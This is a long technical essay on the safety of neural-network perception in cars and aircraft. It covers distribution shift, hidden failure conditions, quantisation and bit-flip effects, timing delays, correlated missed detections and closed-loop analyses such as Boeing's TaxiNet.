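Training rewards any feature that helps match the labels, even if it has little to do with being a person. If most people in the training images are on zebra crossings, stripes on the road can raise the score, and someone who crosses between parked cars may get a lower one. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that models can reach high accuracy by relying on such biases and then fail where the biases are absent.

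Every pedestrian detector tested in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) missed people with their legs together significantly more often than people with their legs apart. People waiting at the kerb often stand with their legs together. The detectors also missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms. Straight arms were three times as common in the data, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain this. The detectors may rely on spread limbs to recognise a person, or they may miss people with their limbs held close because those people cover fewer pixels. The miss rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

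Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a predictor and the data it receives in service. Sometimes only the mix of conditions changes, for example when a manufacturer starts selling a car in a country with long, dark winters. In other cases, new kinds of objects appear, such as electric scooters, or the relation between sensor readings and the correct prediction changes, as it does when a battery ages.

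*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a traffic-sign system running on a small embedded computer. On unlit rural roads, the system scored only 56.6 out of 100 for finding signs, but it classified the signs it found fairly precisely. On signs that looked unfamiliar, its classification accuracy was 37 per cent. Some of these were known signs in an unusual physical form, which more varied training images could help it recognise. Others belonged to none of its 41 classes, so it could not classify them correctly.

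Engineers cannot always guess which conditions will be hard. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared a detector in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness and found it least stable at night. In one night scene it found a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses. In the large traffic-sign test, however, the system did better at night, missing 0.17 per cent of signs compared with 0.67 per cent by day. This may be partly because signs reflect headlights and dark coats do not. People checking the night recordings also had more trouble seeing distant signs, so the true night figure could be higher. Even a clear difference in results between conditions may have another cause. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a lidar detector made more wrong detections in rain, but the rainy scenes also differed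 from the clear ones in location and traffic.

Using a component outside its operational domain takes up part of its permitted failure probability. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) give the example of a stop-sign recogniser built for public streets in Germany. The probability that it misses a stop sign without warning must be at most 0.002. The recogniser is outside its domain if the car crosses into France or the authorities change the sign's design. Since nobody can test everything outside the domain, Kläs and colleagues assume that the recogniser always fails there. If 0.0005 of its uses are outside, they take up a quarter of the permitted failure probability, leaving about 0.0015 for uses inside the domain.

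### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

Collecting more images reduces only some of these errors. Suitable data can reduce model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about which function is right. The detector's errors on children would be of this kind if they came from a shortage of examples. Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains however large the training set is, because the same measurement fits more than one answer.

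Data uncertainty is irreducible only for a given measurement, and a designer can still reduce it with a better sensor or a longer observation. *NightSteps* (2026), a collection of night recordings for predicting whether pedestrians will cross, contains examples of this uncertainty. In one recording, a person stands still while another crosses at a red light, and what the first person will do next depends on circumstances that the footage does not capture. In another, a lamppost hides a poorly lit pedestrian who is about to cross, so the detections stop for a while. More training cannot recover the pedestrian from images that show only the lamppost, but the pedestrian may be visible again a few images later, and a second camera a metre to the side might have kept them in view throughout.

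### How an average conceals a dangerous condition

Training usually aims at a good average. It looks for a function h that minimises

R = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where m is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the label of image xᵢ, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. A condition that supplies 1 per cent of the images supplies only 1 per cent of the terms. Test accuracy is an average as well. In the following invented test, each of 100,000 images shows one pedestrian, and 1,000 of the images come from wet, unlit roads.

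| Condition | Images | Share of images | Missed | Share of misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, unlit road | 1,000 | 1% | 200 | 40% | 80.0% |
| Everything else | 99,000 | 99% | 300 | 60% | 99.7% |
| Total | 100,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% | 99.5% |

The detector misses one person in five on the wet, unlit roads, 66 times its miss rate elsewhere, yet its overall detection rate is still 99.5 per cent. A developer who wants to raise that rate to 99.7 per cent can either eliminate all 200 misses on those roads or cut the other 300 to 100. The second option is likely to be easier because ordinary images are plentiful, but it leaves the detector just as dangerous on wet, unlit roads.

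Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, raise this objection to using average performance as a measure of safety for driverless trains. Gauerhof adds that a function with a lower average may be safer. Suppose a second detector finds 99 per cent of people in both daylight and darkness. It misses 1,000 people in the invented test, twice as many as the first detector, but only 10 of them in the dark. It could still be safer if its extra daylight misses each last a single image and are followed by a correct detection, while the first detector loses the same person in the dark for a second at a time. The counts in the table don't show how long each miss lasts, so they can't establish which detector is safer.

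*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) accepts that faults in a training set are peculiar to machine learning, but concludes that the standard's existing failure analysis applies because these faults can only raise the error rate. This is correct for the component as a whole, but incomplete. If the extra errors all occur under one condition, an engineer who sees only the overall rate will not know which condition to investigate.

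### Failures that raise no alarm

When the detector misses a pedestrian, the braking software still receives a correctly formatted object list on time, as it would if the road were empty. Memory checks pass and no diagnostic code appears, which makes this a silent failure. The detector gives each candidate box a confidence score, but a wrong answer can have a high score, and a person gets no score if the network proposes no box for them.

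In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues define a safety violation as the recogniser reporting no sign when there is one and failing to mark that report as doubtful. A miss with a warning does not count, because the rest of the car can still react.

Abbaspour and colleagues describe a silent failure involving the operational domain. A car has a hands-off driving feature meant for motorways, and its perception system wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car may then leave its lane and hit something. This function received no ASIL under ISO 26262, partly because the driver remains responsible. The analysis under ISO 21448 still found a hazard that could cause severe injuries and needed further assessment.

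Silent misses are also hard to learn from. If the car brakes for a shadow, the driver notices and may complain. If it fails to detect a pedestrian whom the driver has seen, the driver brakes and the log may contain nothing unusual. A manufacturer that relies on complaints and fault codes will therefore hear much more about false alarms than about misses.

### Random fault or design fault?

In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Pai (2023) reported that aviation's standards committees disagreed about whether a learned model has a failure rate. Engineers had already disagreed about the same question for ordinary software. The answer determines whether the standards' numerical limits for random faults apply to the model's errors.

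A wrong prediction can be called systematic because every copy of a network with fixed weights repeats it on the same image, as a design fault would. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and does not help find the design problems behind those failures, and that methods made for hardware suit learned models even less than other software. On this view, assurance means finding the conditions that trigger wrong predictions and correcting the data, the model or the operational domain.

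The opposing argument is that the images arrive by chance, even though the model's answer to each image is fixed. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, would therefore assign part of a safety function's allowance for dangerous random failures to the model's errors. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, compare the effect of surroundings on a classifier's error probability to the effect of temperature on hardware's failure probability. Assurance then means measuring the error probability on representative data and using it in the calculation for the whole system. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, did this for freight trains and concluded that a single learned channel cannot reach SIL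 3.

Pai's 2025 paper contains a formula that has room for both arguments:

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term 1_f(x) is 1 if the model is wrong about x and 0 if it is right, and it is fixed once training ends. P(x), the probability that x occurs, depends on where and when people drive. Kläs and colleagues similarly describe the faults as systematic but say that engineers can estimate the probability that operation will activate them.

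The design-fault view is right about the remedy, but it offers no way to tell when the search for faults is finished. After a team has dealt with low sun and with children, it has no estimate of the faults that remain, and Kläs and colleagues consider remaining faults especially likely in learned components. Retraining can also introduce new errors, because it may change the network's outputs for images unrelated to the repair.

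The error-probability view gives an estimate that holds only for a particular input distribution P(x). If wet, unlit roads made up 10 per cent of the images in the invented test instead of 1 per cent, accuracy would fall from 99.5 to 97.7 per cent with no change to the weights. A hardware failure rate also holds only for stated conditions, such as temperature. But engineers know that temperature matters and can measure it, whereas nobody has a complete list of the conditions that affect a detector. Worn parts also tend to fail at different times in different cars, while glare at one street corner can cause detection errors in every car that passes that afternoon.

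Treating errors as random becomes risky when it leads engineers to treat them as independent too. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. It examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of them. It must not miss a sign in more than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. If the detector misses 10 per cent of images independently, the system fails about 5 times in 100,000, well within the limit. But consecutive images of one sign share the same light and dirt. In the extreme case, the detector misses a given sign in all 12 images or in none, and the same 10 per cent miss rate makes the system fail in one operation out of ten, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, uses the assumption only to set requirements, and asks for verification with data that preserve the dependence. That verification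 is essential because a detector with independent misses and one with fully dependent misses would both pass a test of the per-image miss rate.

Researchers agree on the formula but disagree about whether anyone can know P(x) well enough. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk, where the probabilities of the outcomes are known, from epistemic uncertainty, where they are at least partly unknown. A detector on a fixed shuttle route that the operator has recorded for a year is close to a case of risk, while one in a car sold on four continents is closer to a case of epistemic uncertainty. Kläs and colleagues ask for two arguments in the safety case, one that the developers have removed faults as far as reasonably practicable and one that the remaining failure probability meets a target. The first argument still has value if the estimate of P(x) turns out to be wrong.

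## How the embedded computer changes or delays the prediction

The formulas in the previous section describe the network as its developers trained and tested it, usually on a workstation with 32-bit arithmetic. The car runs a converted copy on a small chip. The copy's predictions can differ from the original's, and radiation or worn hardware can corrupt its numbers. A correct prediction can also arrive too late for the car to stop.

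### Fitting the network onto the chip

A converter first rewrites the network in operations that the chip supports. According to *AIPC* (2026), a paper on deployment to Qualcomm chips, developers often have to replace unsupported operations with equivalent ones, and the tools may rearrange data in memory so that the original preprocessing code no longer fits. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, found that just changing how images were resized and cropped lowered accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times as much as compressing the network to 8-bit numbers did.

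A compiler then fuses neighbouring operations. For example, it may merge a convolution (a small filter that slides over the image), a scaling step and the removal of negative values, so that the chip need not write intermediate results to memory. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so reordering operations can change the last digits of the result. This is usually harmless. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four widely used tools and compared every answer with the original's. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the original answer on all 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. One tool's default setting, which rounds more coarsely to save time, changed up to nine answers per network.

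Quantisation, the compression to 8-bit numbers, changes more. It replaces each number x with a whole number q between −128 and 127:

q = round(x / s)

The scale s is the size of one step. With s = 0.005, a weight of 0.5 becomes 100, and a weight of 0.503 becomes 101, which stands for 0.505. Engineers can read the range of the weights from the trained network, but the range of the intermediate results depends on the images. They therefore run a few hundred calibration images through the network and choose the scales from the values that appear. If these images were all taken in daylight, the scales may fit night images badly.

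The chip multiplies the 8-bit numbers, adds the products exactly in a 32-bit sum, and scales the sum back to 8 bits for the next layer. Chips round differently in this last step, and Shin attributes much of the disagreement between devices to this rounding.

### Same accuracy, different answers

In Rane's test, one 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changed 4.07 per cent of its answers while accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. The conversion corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, and the remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Two conversions that differed only in their 256 calibration images disagreed on 3.44 per cent of the answers. Converting two networks designed for phones reduced their accuracy by between 2.6 and 84 percentage points, which any accuracy test would reveal.

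Shin ran the same 8-bit file, with the same scales, on different chips. Two processors that used the same integer routines agreed on all 1,000 test images, while pairs with different routines agreed on 958 to 965. In 32-bit arithmetic, every pair tested agreed on all 1,000. The most serious failure occurred on a Qualcomm accelerator, which ignored the scales in the file. Accuracy fell from 75 to 0.5 per cent, although the network compiled and ran without an error message. Another manufacturer's compiler stopped with an error on the same kind of file, which is safer because a model that does not compile cannot be deployed.

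A short test on the device would reveal an accuracy of 0.5 per cent, but changes that leave accuracy intact are harder to notice. Rane found that these mostly affect images for which the original network's two best answers had nearly equal scores. In a pedestrian detector, the corresponding cases would be people whose scores lie just above the threshold, such as someone far away or half hidden by a parked car. Both studies mainly counted changed classifications, so the share of changed detections could be different.

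Test results from the workstation therefore do not automatically apply to the car, and neither does a mathematical proof about the original network. Rane proposes a quick check that compares the original network's answers with the converted copy's on the 200 images for which the original's answer is least certain. The check flagged all 40 image-classifier conversions that changed at least 0.5 per cent of answers, and none of the 27 that changed nothing. It shows that a conversion has changed the network's behaviour, but engineers still have to find out whether the changes are dangerous. They also have to repeat the check after every compiler update or change of chip.

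### What one flipped bit does

A bit flip changes a stored or computed 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Cosmic radiation, low supply voltage and ageing hardware can all cause one. The damage depends on which bit it is. The usual 32-bit format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and represents

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For 0.5, the fraction is zero and the stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷.

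| Bit of 0.5 that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so flipping one bit changes it by at most 128 steps. With the scale of 0.005, flipping the top bit turns 100 into −28, which changes the weight from 0.5 to −0.14. This is a large error for one weight, but it cannot outweigh the combined effect of thousands of others, as a weight of 10³⁸ can. However, the scales are often still floating-point numbers, and a bit flip in one of them can distort a whole layer.

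A bit flip in an intermediate result normally disappears with the next image, while a flipped weight stays wrong until the computer reloads the network. Later layers may remove the effect of either error or spread it. Many networks set negative values to zero, which removes a wrong value if it is negative. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so it discards a wrong value that is too small but passes on one that is too large. Convolution with filters of three by three pixels spreads one wrong value to nine positions after one layer and 25 after two. Researchers call an error critical if it changes the classification or detection, and tolerable if it does not. For example, an error that lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.93 to 0.91 is tolerable if the detector still reports the person.

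### Injected faults and particle beams

In fault injection, researchers deliberately change bits and observe the output. In an early study from 2017, Li and colleagues injected faults into networks running on specialised accelerators. According to *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022), they examined how a fault's effect depends on the number format, the values, the layer type and how often the hardware reuses the data. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports that flips in the high exponent bits caused by far the largest deviations.

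*Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) confirms this for two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network. When random bits in the weights were flipped, average accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than six flips among about 180 million bits. In the version with 16-bit numbers, where each bit position was tested separately, only the highest exponent bit had a large effect. In the 32-bit version, one random flip in 32 hits that bit, so the average accuracy probably combines results from many undamaged networks and a few ruined ones.

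In driver assistance, too, the harm from bit flips depends on which weights they hit. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a production driver-assistance network in a simulator and flipped two bits at a time. Random flips were almost always harmless, but flips in a few critical weights often led to hazards. Testing with random flips can therefore miss the most dangerous weights.

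Single flips are also too simple a model of real faults. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). About half of the corrupted outputs became zero, and fewer than 40 per cent of the rest had exactly one wrong bit. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) compared simulations with real neutron damage to data-centre GPUs. On street images with pedestrians, injecting single flips underestimated the rate of missed or false detections by a factor of 8.66.

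A particle beam strikes the whole chip, so researchers don't have to guess what a fault looks like. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, exposed a small 8-bit accelerator to neutrons for 266 hours. One minute in the beam equalled about 1,844 years of natural exposure. A computer outside the beam compared each output with the correct one. The larger of two standard networks was more accurate, at 97 per cent against 93, but produced wrong numbers 5.3 times as often. Most errors were tolerable, except in the first stage, which condenses the image into a short list of numbers. There, 15 per cent of errors in the smaller network and 20 per cent in the larger one changed the classification. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that up to 61 per cent of errors were critical on their GPUs, so the share measured on one chip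 and network is a poor guide to the share on another.

*Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023) reports that an accelerator on a programmable chip would fail every four months on average at 40,000 feet, or every 87 months if tolerable errors are not counted. The 87-month interval corresponds to about 16,000 FIT (failures per billion hours). Neutrons are several hundred times more common at that altitude than at sea level, so the rate on the road would be a few tens of FIT. ASIL D allows 10 FIT for the whole function. The comparison is rough because not every wrong classification is dangerous, but it suggests that an unprotected accelerator could use up the entire allowance.

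*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a failure appears from outside. An embedded board classified the same ten images repeatedly in a proton beam. It stopped working seven times, and recovery took anything from restarting a program to switching off the power. Twice, the board kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer episode, it classified 61 images correctly and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten images showed a bird. The answers came at the normal pace, and the system log, a memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The episode ended only when the test program reloaded the accelerator on schedule. At 30 images a second, 39 wrong answers would last 1.3 seconds, in which the car would travel 26 metres. The experiment concerned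 space radiation, so it cannot show how often this would happen on a road.

Short tests may also give a false impression of stability. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a small network kept its accuracy through runs of about 20 minutes in a neutron beam, but lost much of it abruptly in two of six four-hour runs.

### What protection costs

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each group of data bits, typically eight for every 64. When the data is read, the hardware recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. The pattern of mismatches identifies a single flipped bit, which the hardware flips back. Range clipping limits a layer's outputs to their normal range. If a layer normally never produces more than 12, the software replaces an output of 10³⁸ with 12 or zero. Duplicated execution runs the network twice and compares the results, and a third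 run allows a majority vote.

The table combines costs from Ahmadilivani and colleagues, Tung and colleagues and Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*.

| Protection | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | 7–20% more memory, 2–3% slower | Corrects one flip per group, detects two | Faults in arithmetic or control circuits, some larger groups of flips |
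| Check for infinite or invalid numbers | Very small | About 1% of corrupted values in simulated GPU defects | Zeros and plausible wrong numbers |
| Range clipping | Often retraining or some accuracy | Values outside the normal range | Wrong values inside the range |
| Two runs | Twice the computation | Passing faults that affect one run | A flipped weight that both runs read |
| Three runs with a vote | Three times the computation | Corrects a fault in one run | The same shared faults |

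Error-correcting memory is the most common of these measures in commercial hardware, but it protects only what is in memory. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that it cut the total error rate on their GPUs by a factor of ten without reducing the critical errors, many of which came from unprotected circuits. Range clipping misses corrupted values that fall within the normal range. Half of the corrupted values in the simulation by Tung and colleagues were zero, which is a normal value in most layers. If the values that indicate a pedestrian become zero, the network fails to detect the pedestrian.

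Selective protection covers only the parts of a network where errors do the most harm. Coelho and colleagues suggest duplicating only the critical first stage, which needs a small fraction of the computation. Ahmadilivani and colleagues overwrite the two least important fraction bits of each weight with copies of the highest exponent bit, then take a majority vote of the three. This uses no extra memory. The networks still worked at three bit flips per 100,000 bits, while error-correcting memory kept accuracy high only up to about one per 100,000. However, the method protects only stored weights, and it doesn't apply to 8-bit integer weights, which have no exponent bit.

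Zheng and colleagues sort the bits of each value into those that hardly matter, those that a range check can verify, and those that can silently corrupt the result. Their method places computations with many bits of the third kind in a small area of reliable memory, and the main processor checks the weights against its own copy. This slowed the networks by less than 9 per cent and preserved accuracy with about 4,000 bit flips. Running everything through the reliable memory would have made the networks more than 1,000 times slower.

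All these measures only restore the output the network would have given on fault-free hardware, even if that output is wrong. This is one reason to use a different model in a second channel.

### Answers that arrive late

At 20 metres a second, a car travels two metres during a delay of 100 milliseconds, and the car in the braking example has five metres to spare. Engineers therefore need the worst-case execution time, the longest that the computation can take on its hardware under any permitted input and load. A typical detector performs the same operations on every image, which makes its execution time more predictable, but merging overlapping boxes takes longer when the image shows a crowd, and other programs using the same hardware can cause delays. On a GPU, engineers usually have to measure the time and add a margin, and the true worst case may be longer than any run they measured.

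*GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) timed five networks for 50,000 runs each while other programs wrote files and used memory. One network normally took 0.83 milliseconds but once stalled for about 98 milliseconds, in which a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels nearly two metres. A single stall that long raises the average of 50,000 runs by only 0.002 milliseconds. The stall occurred even though the program that controlled the GPU had a processor core to itself. For every image, that program has to go through the operating system to start the GPU's work, and other activity there can delay it.

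Sinha and colleagues at Nvidia moved this control onto the GPU. The gap between the fastest and slowest runs then stayed below 0.1 milliseconds for all five networks. They tested their own method on their company's hardware, and they acknowledge that programs on the GPU can still slow each other down.

Much of that slowdown comes from shared memory. *PairSight* (2026) approximates the time of an operation as

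T ≈ T_compute + N_miss × (L_base + Q_shared)

where N_miss is the number of accesses that go to the shared part of the memory system, L_base is the time each takes when nothing else is running, and Q_shared is the wait caused by other programs. *Ripple* (2026) measured the effect on a chip whose processor and GPU share one memory. The average access by the processor took 126 nanoseconds alone and 284 while the GPU was reading heavily. For a program that makes 50,000 such accesses one after another, the total rises from 6.3 to 14.2 milliseconds, although its code and data are the same.

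Changes made during conversion can also cause delays. Shin found that 8-bit arithmetic made a network about twice as fast on some processors but 1.65 to 1.76 times slower on two that lacked a suitable instruction. In another case, a missing library file caused the network to run on the CPU instead of the GPU without a warning. The time per image rose from 0.41 to 11.83 milliseconds, which a test of the outputs alone could have missed.

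A camera that records 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. If the network needs 40 milliseconds per image and the software queues every image, the delay grows by 200 milliseconds every second, which is four metres of travel at 20 metres per second. Designers limit the delay by skipping to the newest image, although the object list then updates less often. If the detector stops, its last list may stay in memory, and the braking software may keep reading a list that shows an empty road, which was correct half a second ago. The list is still valid in form, so the software can detect that it is out of date only by checking its timestamp against a maximum permitted age.

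### When the more accurate model is less safe

Ordinary accuracy tests compare an output with the image it came from, however long the computation took. Streaming perception tests compare the output with the world when the output becomes available, so a slow detector scores lower because objects have moved in the meantime. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how researchers began to judge detectors on accuracy and delay together, and reports that fast detectors lose less accuracy under this test.

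In braking, a detector's delay can matter more than its accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 20 metres a second when a pedestrian appears 30 metres ahead. The brakes take 100 milliseconds to build up pressure, and the car then needs 25 metres to stop. A fast detector finds the pedestrian in 90 per cent of images and takes 30 milliseconds per image, while a slow one finds 97 per cent and takes 200. Even if the slow detector finds the pedestrian in its first image, full braking starts after 300 milliseconds, when the car has travelled six metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 4 metres a second. The fast detector can process four images in time to prevent the collision, so it can miss the pedestrian in one of them, although the same glare or dirt could spoil all four.

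The slow detector could still be the better choice if it recognised pedestrians from at least 3.4 metres farther away than the faster one, because the vehicle travels that distance at this speed during the extra 170 milliseconds. A single accuracy figure does not show how far away a detector recognises pedestrians.

Forecasting can partly compensate for the delay. Some systems track each object's position and speed and calculate where it will be when the result is ready. Others use a detector trained to output the positions expected in the next image. The car's own motion is easy to include, but a pedestrian's is harder because someone standing at the kerb may step into the road during the delay. Forecasts also cannot include a person who was still hidden behind a parked car in the last image the network processed.

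## How single errors become hazards in the running system

A wrong prediction does harm only through how the rest of the system responds to it. In a car, an error in the detector's object list must pass through the tracker, the planning software and the physics of the car before it causes a collision. These can absorb a brief error but not a longer one.

### What absorbs a single miss

A tracker keeps a record, called a track, of each object's estimated position and speed. For every new image, it predicts each object's current position, matches these predictions with the new detections, and moves each estimate part of the way towards its detection. This filtering averages out random noise but does not correct a constant offset. If a tracked pedestrian has no matching detection, the tracker keeps predicting their position for a set number of images before deleting the track. Most trackers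 also wait for several detections before reporting a new object, so one misread shadow does not trigger the brakes.

The planning software predicts where the objects will go and chooses how the car should respond. Even at full braking, the car's speed changes by only about a quarter of a metre per second in the 33 milliseconds between two images, so one wrong command has little effect.

A tracker can compensate for missed detections only briefly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. At 30 images a second, those 14 misses would last less than half a second.

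A tracker also cannot fill in missed detections of a person it has never recorded. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of the car in the braking example, the car can stop with five metres to spare if it brakes immediately. If the system misses the pedestrian in the first ten images, the car travels 6.7 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 5 metres a second, even if the brakes respond instantly.

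### Ten misses in a row

Suppose the detector misses a visible pedestrian in 5 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing ten given images in a row is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

Now suppose that the average is still 5 per cent, but that after each miss the next image is a miss with 90 per cent probability. The probability becomes

0.05 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.02

The second model is a two-state Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If misses were independent, a gap of ten or more images would begin about once in 11,000 years of continuously watching pedestrians, but in the Markov chain one begins every 17 seconds on average.

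| Average miss rate | Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a gap | Probability of missing ten given images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% (independent) | 1.05 images | 10⁻¹³ |
| 5% | 50% | 2 images | 0.01% |
| 5% | 90% | 10 images | 1.9% |
| 1% | 90% | 10 images | 0.4% |

The tendency of misses to follow one another therefore matters more than the average miss rate. Cutting the average rate from 5 to 1 per cent makes the long gap five times rarer, while cutting the chance that one miss follows another from 90 to 50 per cent makes it about 200 times rarer. A detector that misses 1 per cent of images in long gaps is more dangerous here than one that misses 5 per cent in short gaps.

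The 90 per cent figure is invented, but detection failures can be expected to persist. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detection depends mainly on hidden features of the object and its surroundings, such as a dark coat or poor light, which seldom change from one image to the next. Its tracker therefore gives each object a "detectable" state that follows a Markov chain.

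Correlation between misses also changes what a gap in detections implies. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian and then misses them in the next ten images. Ignoring false detections, a tracker that assumes independent misses calculates that this gap is ten trillion times more likely if the person has gone than if they are still there. If 90 per cent of misses are followed by another miss, the ratio is only about 500. This justifies keeping the track for longer, although the car may then brake for people who have left.

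### Replacing the sensor and the model with their errors

Long gaps are too rare to study comfortably on a test track, and realistic synthetic camera images take a lot of computation. A perception error model leaves out both the camera and the network. The simulator knows where every object is, and the error model removes some objects from the list and shifts others before the driving software receives it. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write this as

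PEM(W) = W + E

where W is the true set of objects and E is the error. The driving software reacts to W + E, its reaction changes the scene, and the loop continues until the car stops safely or hits something.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues set the errors by hand in an earlier version of the model, described in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They used a two-state Markov chain to vary the detection rate separately from the average length of the gaps in detection, because losing an object for a long interval can matter more than the average error. For the 2023 model, Piazzoni and colleagues derived the errors from data by running Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded street scenes and comparing its object lists with the labels. They grouped the results by the object's direction and distance from the car and by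 how much of it was visible. For each group, they fitted the chances of gaining and losing a detection and a normal distribution of position errors.

They then simulated three situations 500 times each with errors from a camera, a lidar, or all sensors together. The table shows how often the car came within a metre of the obstacle, which they consider as severe as a collision.

| Situation | Camera | Lidar | All sensors |
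|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses in front of the car | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower car ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera version detected the crossing pedestrian about as often as the others did. It failed because it misjudged the pedestrian's position, so the software did not recognise the coming collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem. The situation with both the pedestrian and a slower car ahead was safer than the one with the pedestrian alone, because the car made the software drive more cautiously.

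The 99.2 per cent cannot be used as a forecast for real cars with cameras, because the model contains no false detections and draws a new random position error at every step, although real errors often persist. The labels also come only twice a second, so a gap of ten images at 30 images a second could fall between two labels. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that proper validation would need physical tests.

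The same approach can guide controller design. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) represents perception by two errors, missed detections and measurement noise, because a full model of the sensor and network would be too complex to analyse together with the controller.

### A camera that keeps an aircraft on the centreline

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

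Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, studied the errors of such a network, trained on simulated images of a clear noon. They fitted a second statistical model that predicts the size and spread of the network's error for each image. On clear and overcast noon images, 68 per cent of the errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 91 per cent within two. A normal distribution would give 68 and 95 per cent, so errors beyond two standard deviations were nearly twice as common as predicted. The predicted spread shifted in fog and in evening light, and they conclude that neither model can be trusted in those conditions.

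In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied how a vision network's errors affect the system it helps control. On 11,108 images, the network's distance estimates were off by an average of 1.2 metres and its angle estimates by 7.9 degrees. They sorted the distances into five bands and counted how often the network chose each one.

| True position | Images | Correct band | Placed on the centreline |
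|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | 84% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

The network is most accurate when the aircraft needs no correction. Near the edges, it often estimates that the aircraft is closer to the centre than it is, so the controller may steer back too little or not at all.

Păsăreanu and colleagues turned these counts into probabilities and combined them with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. They then used the program PRISM to calculate the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway (stray more than 8 metres from the centreline) or turn more than 35 degrees. The published probabilities can also be multiplied by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, has a 0.9 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps and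 a 1.7 per cent chance of turning too far. Within 29 steps, nearly half of all runs end in one of these failures.

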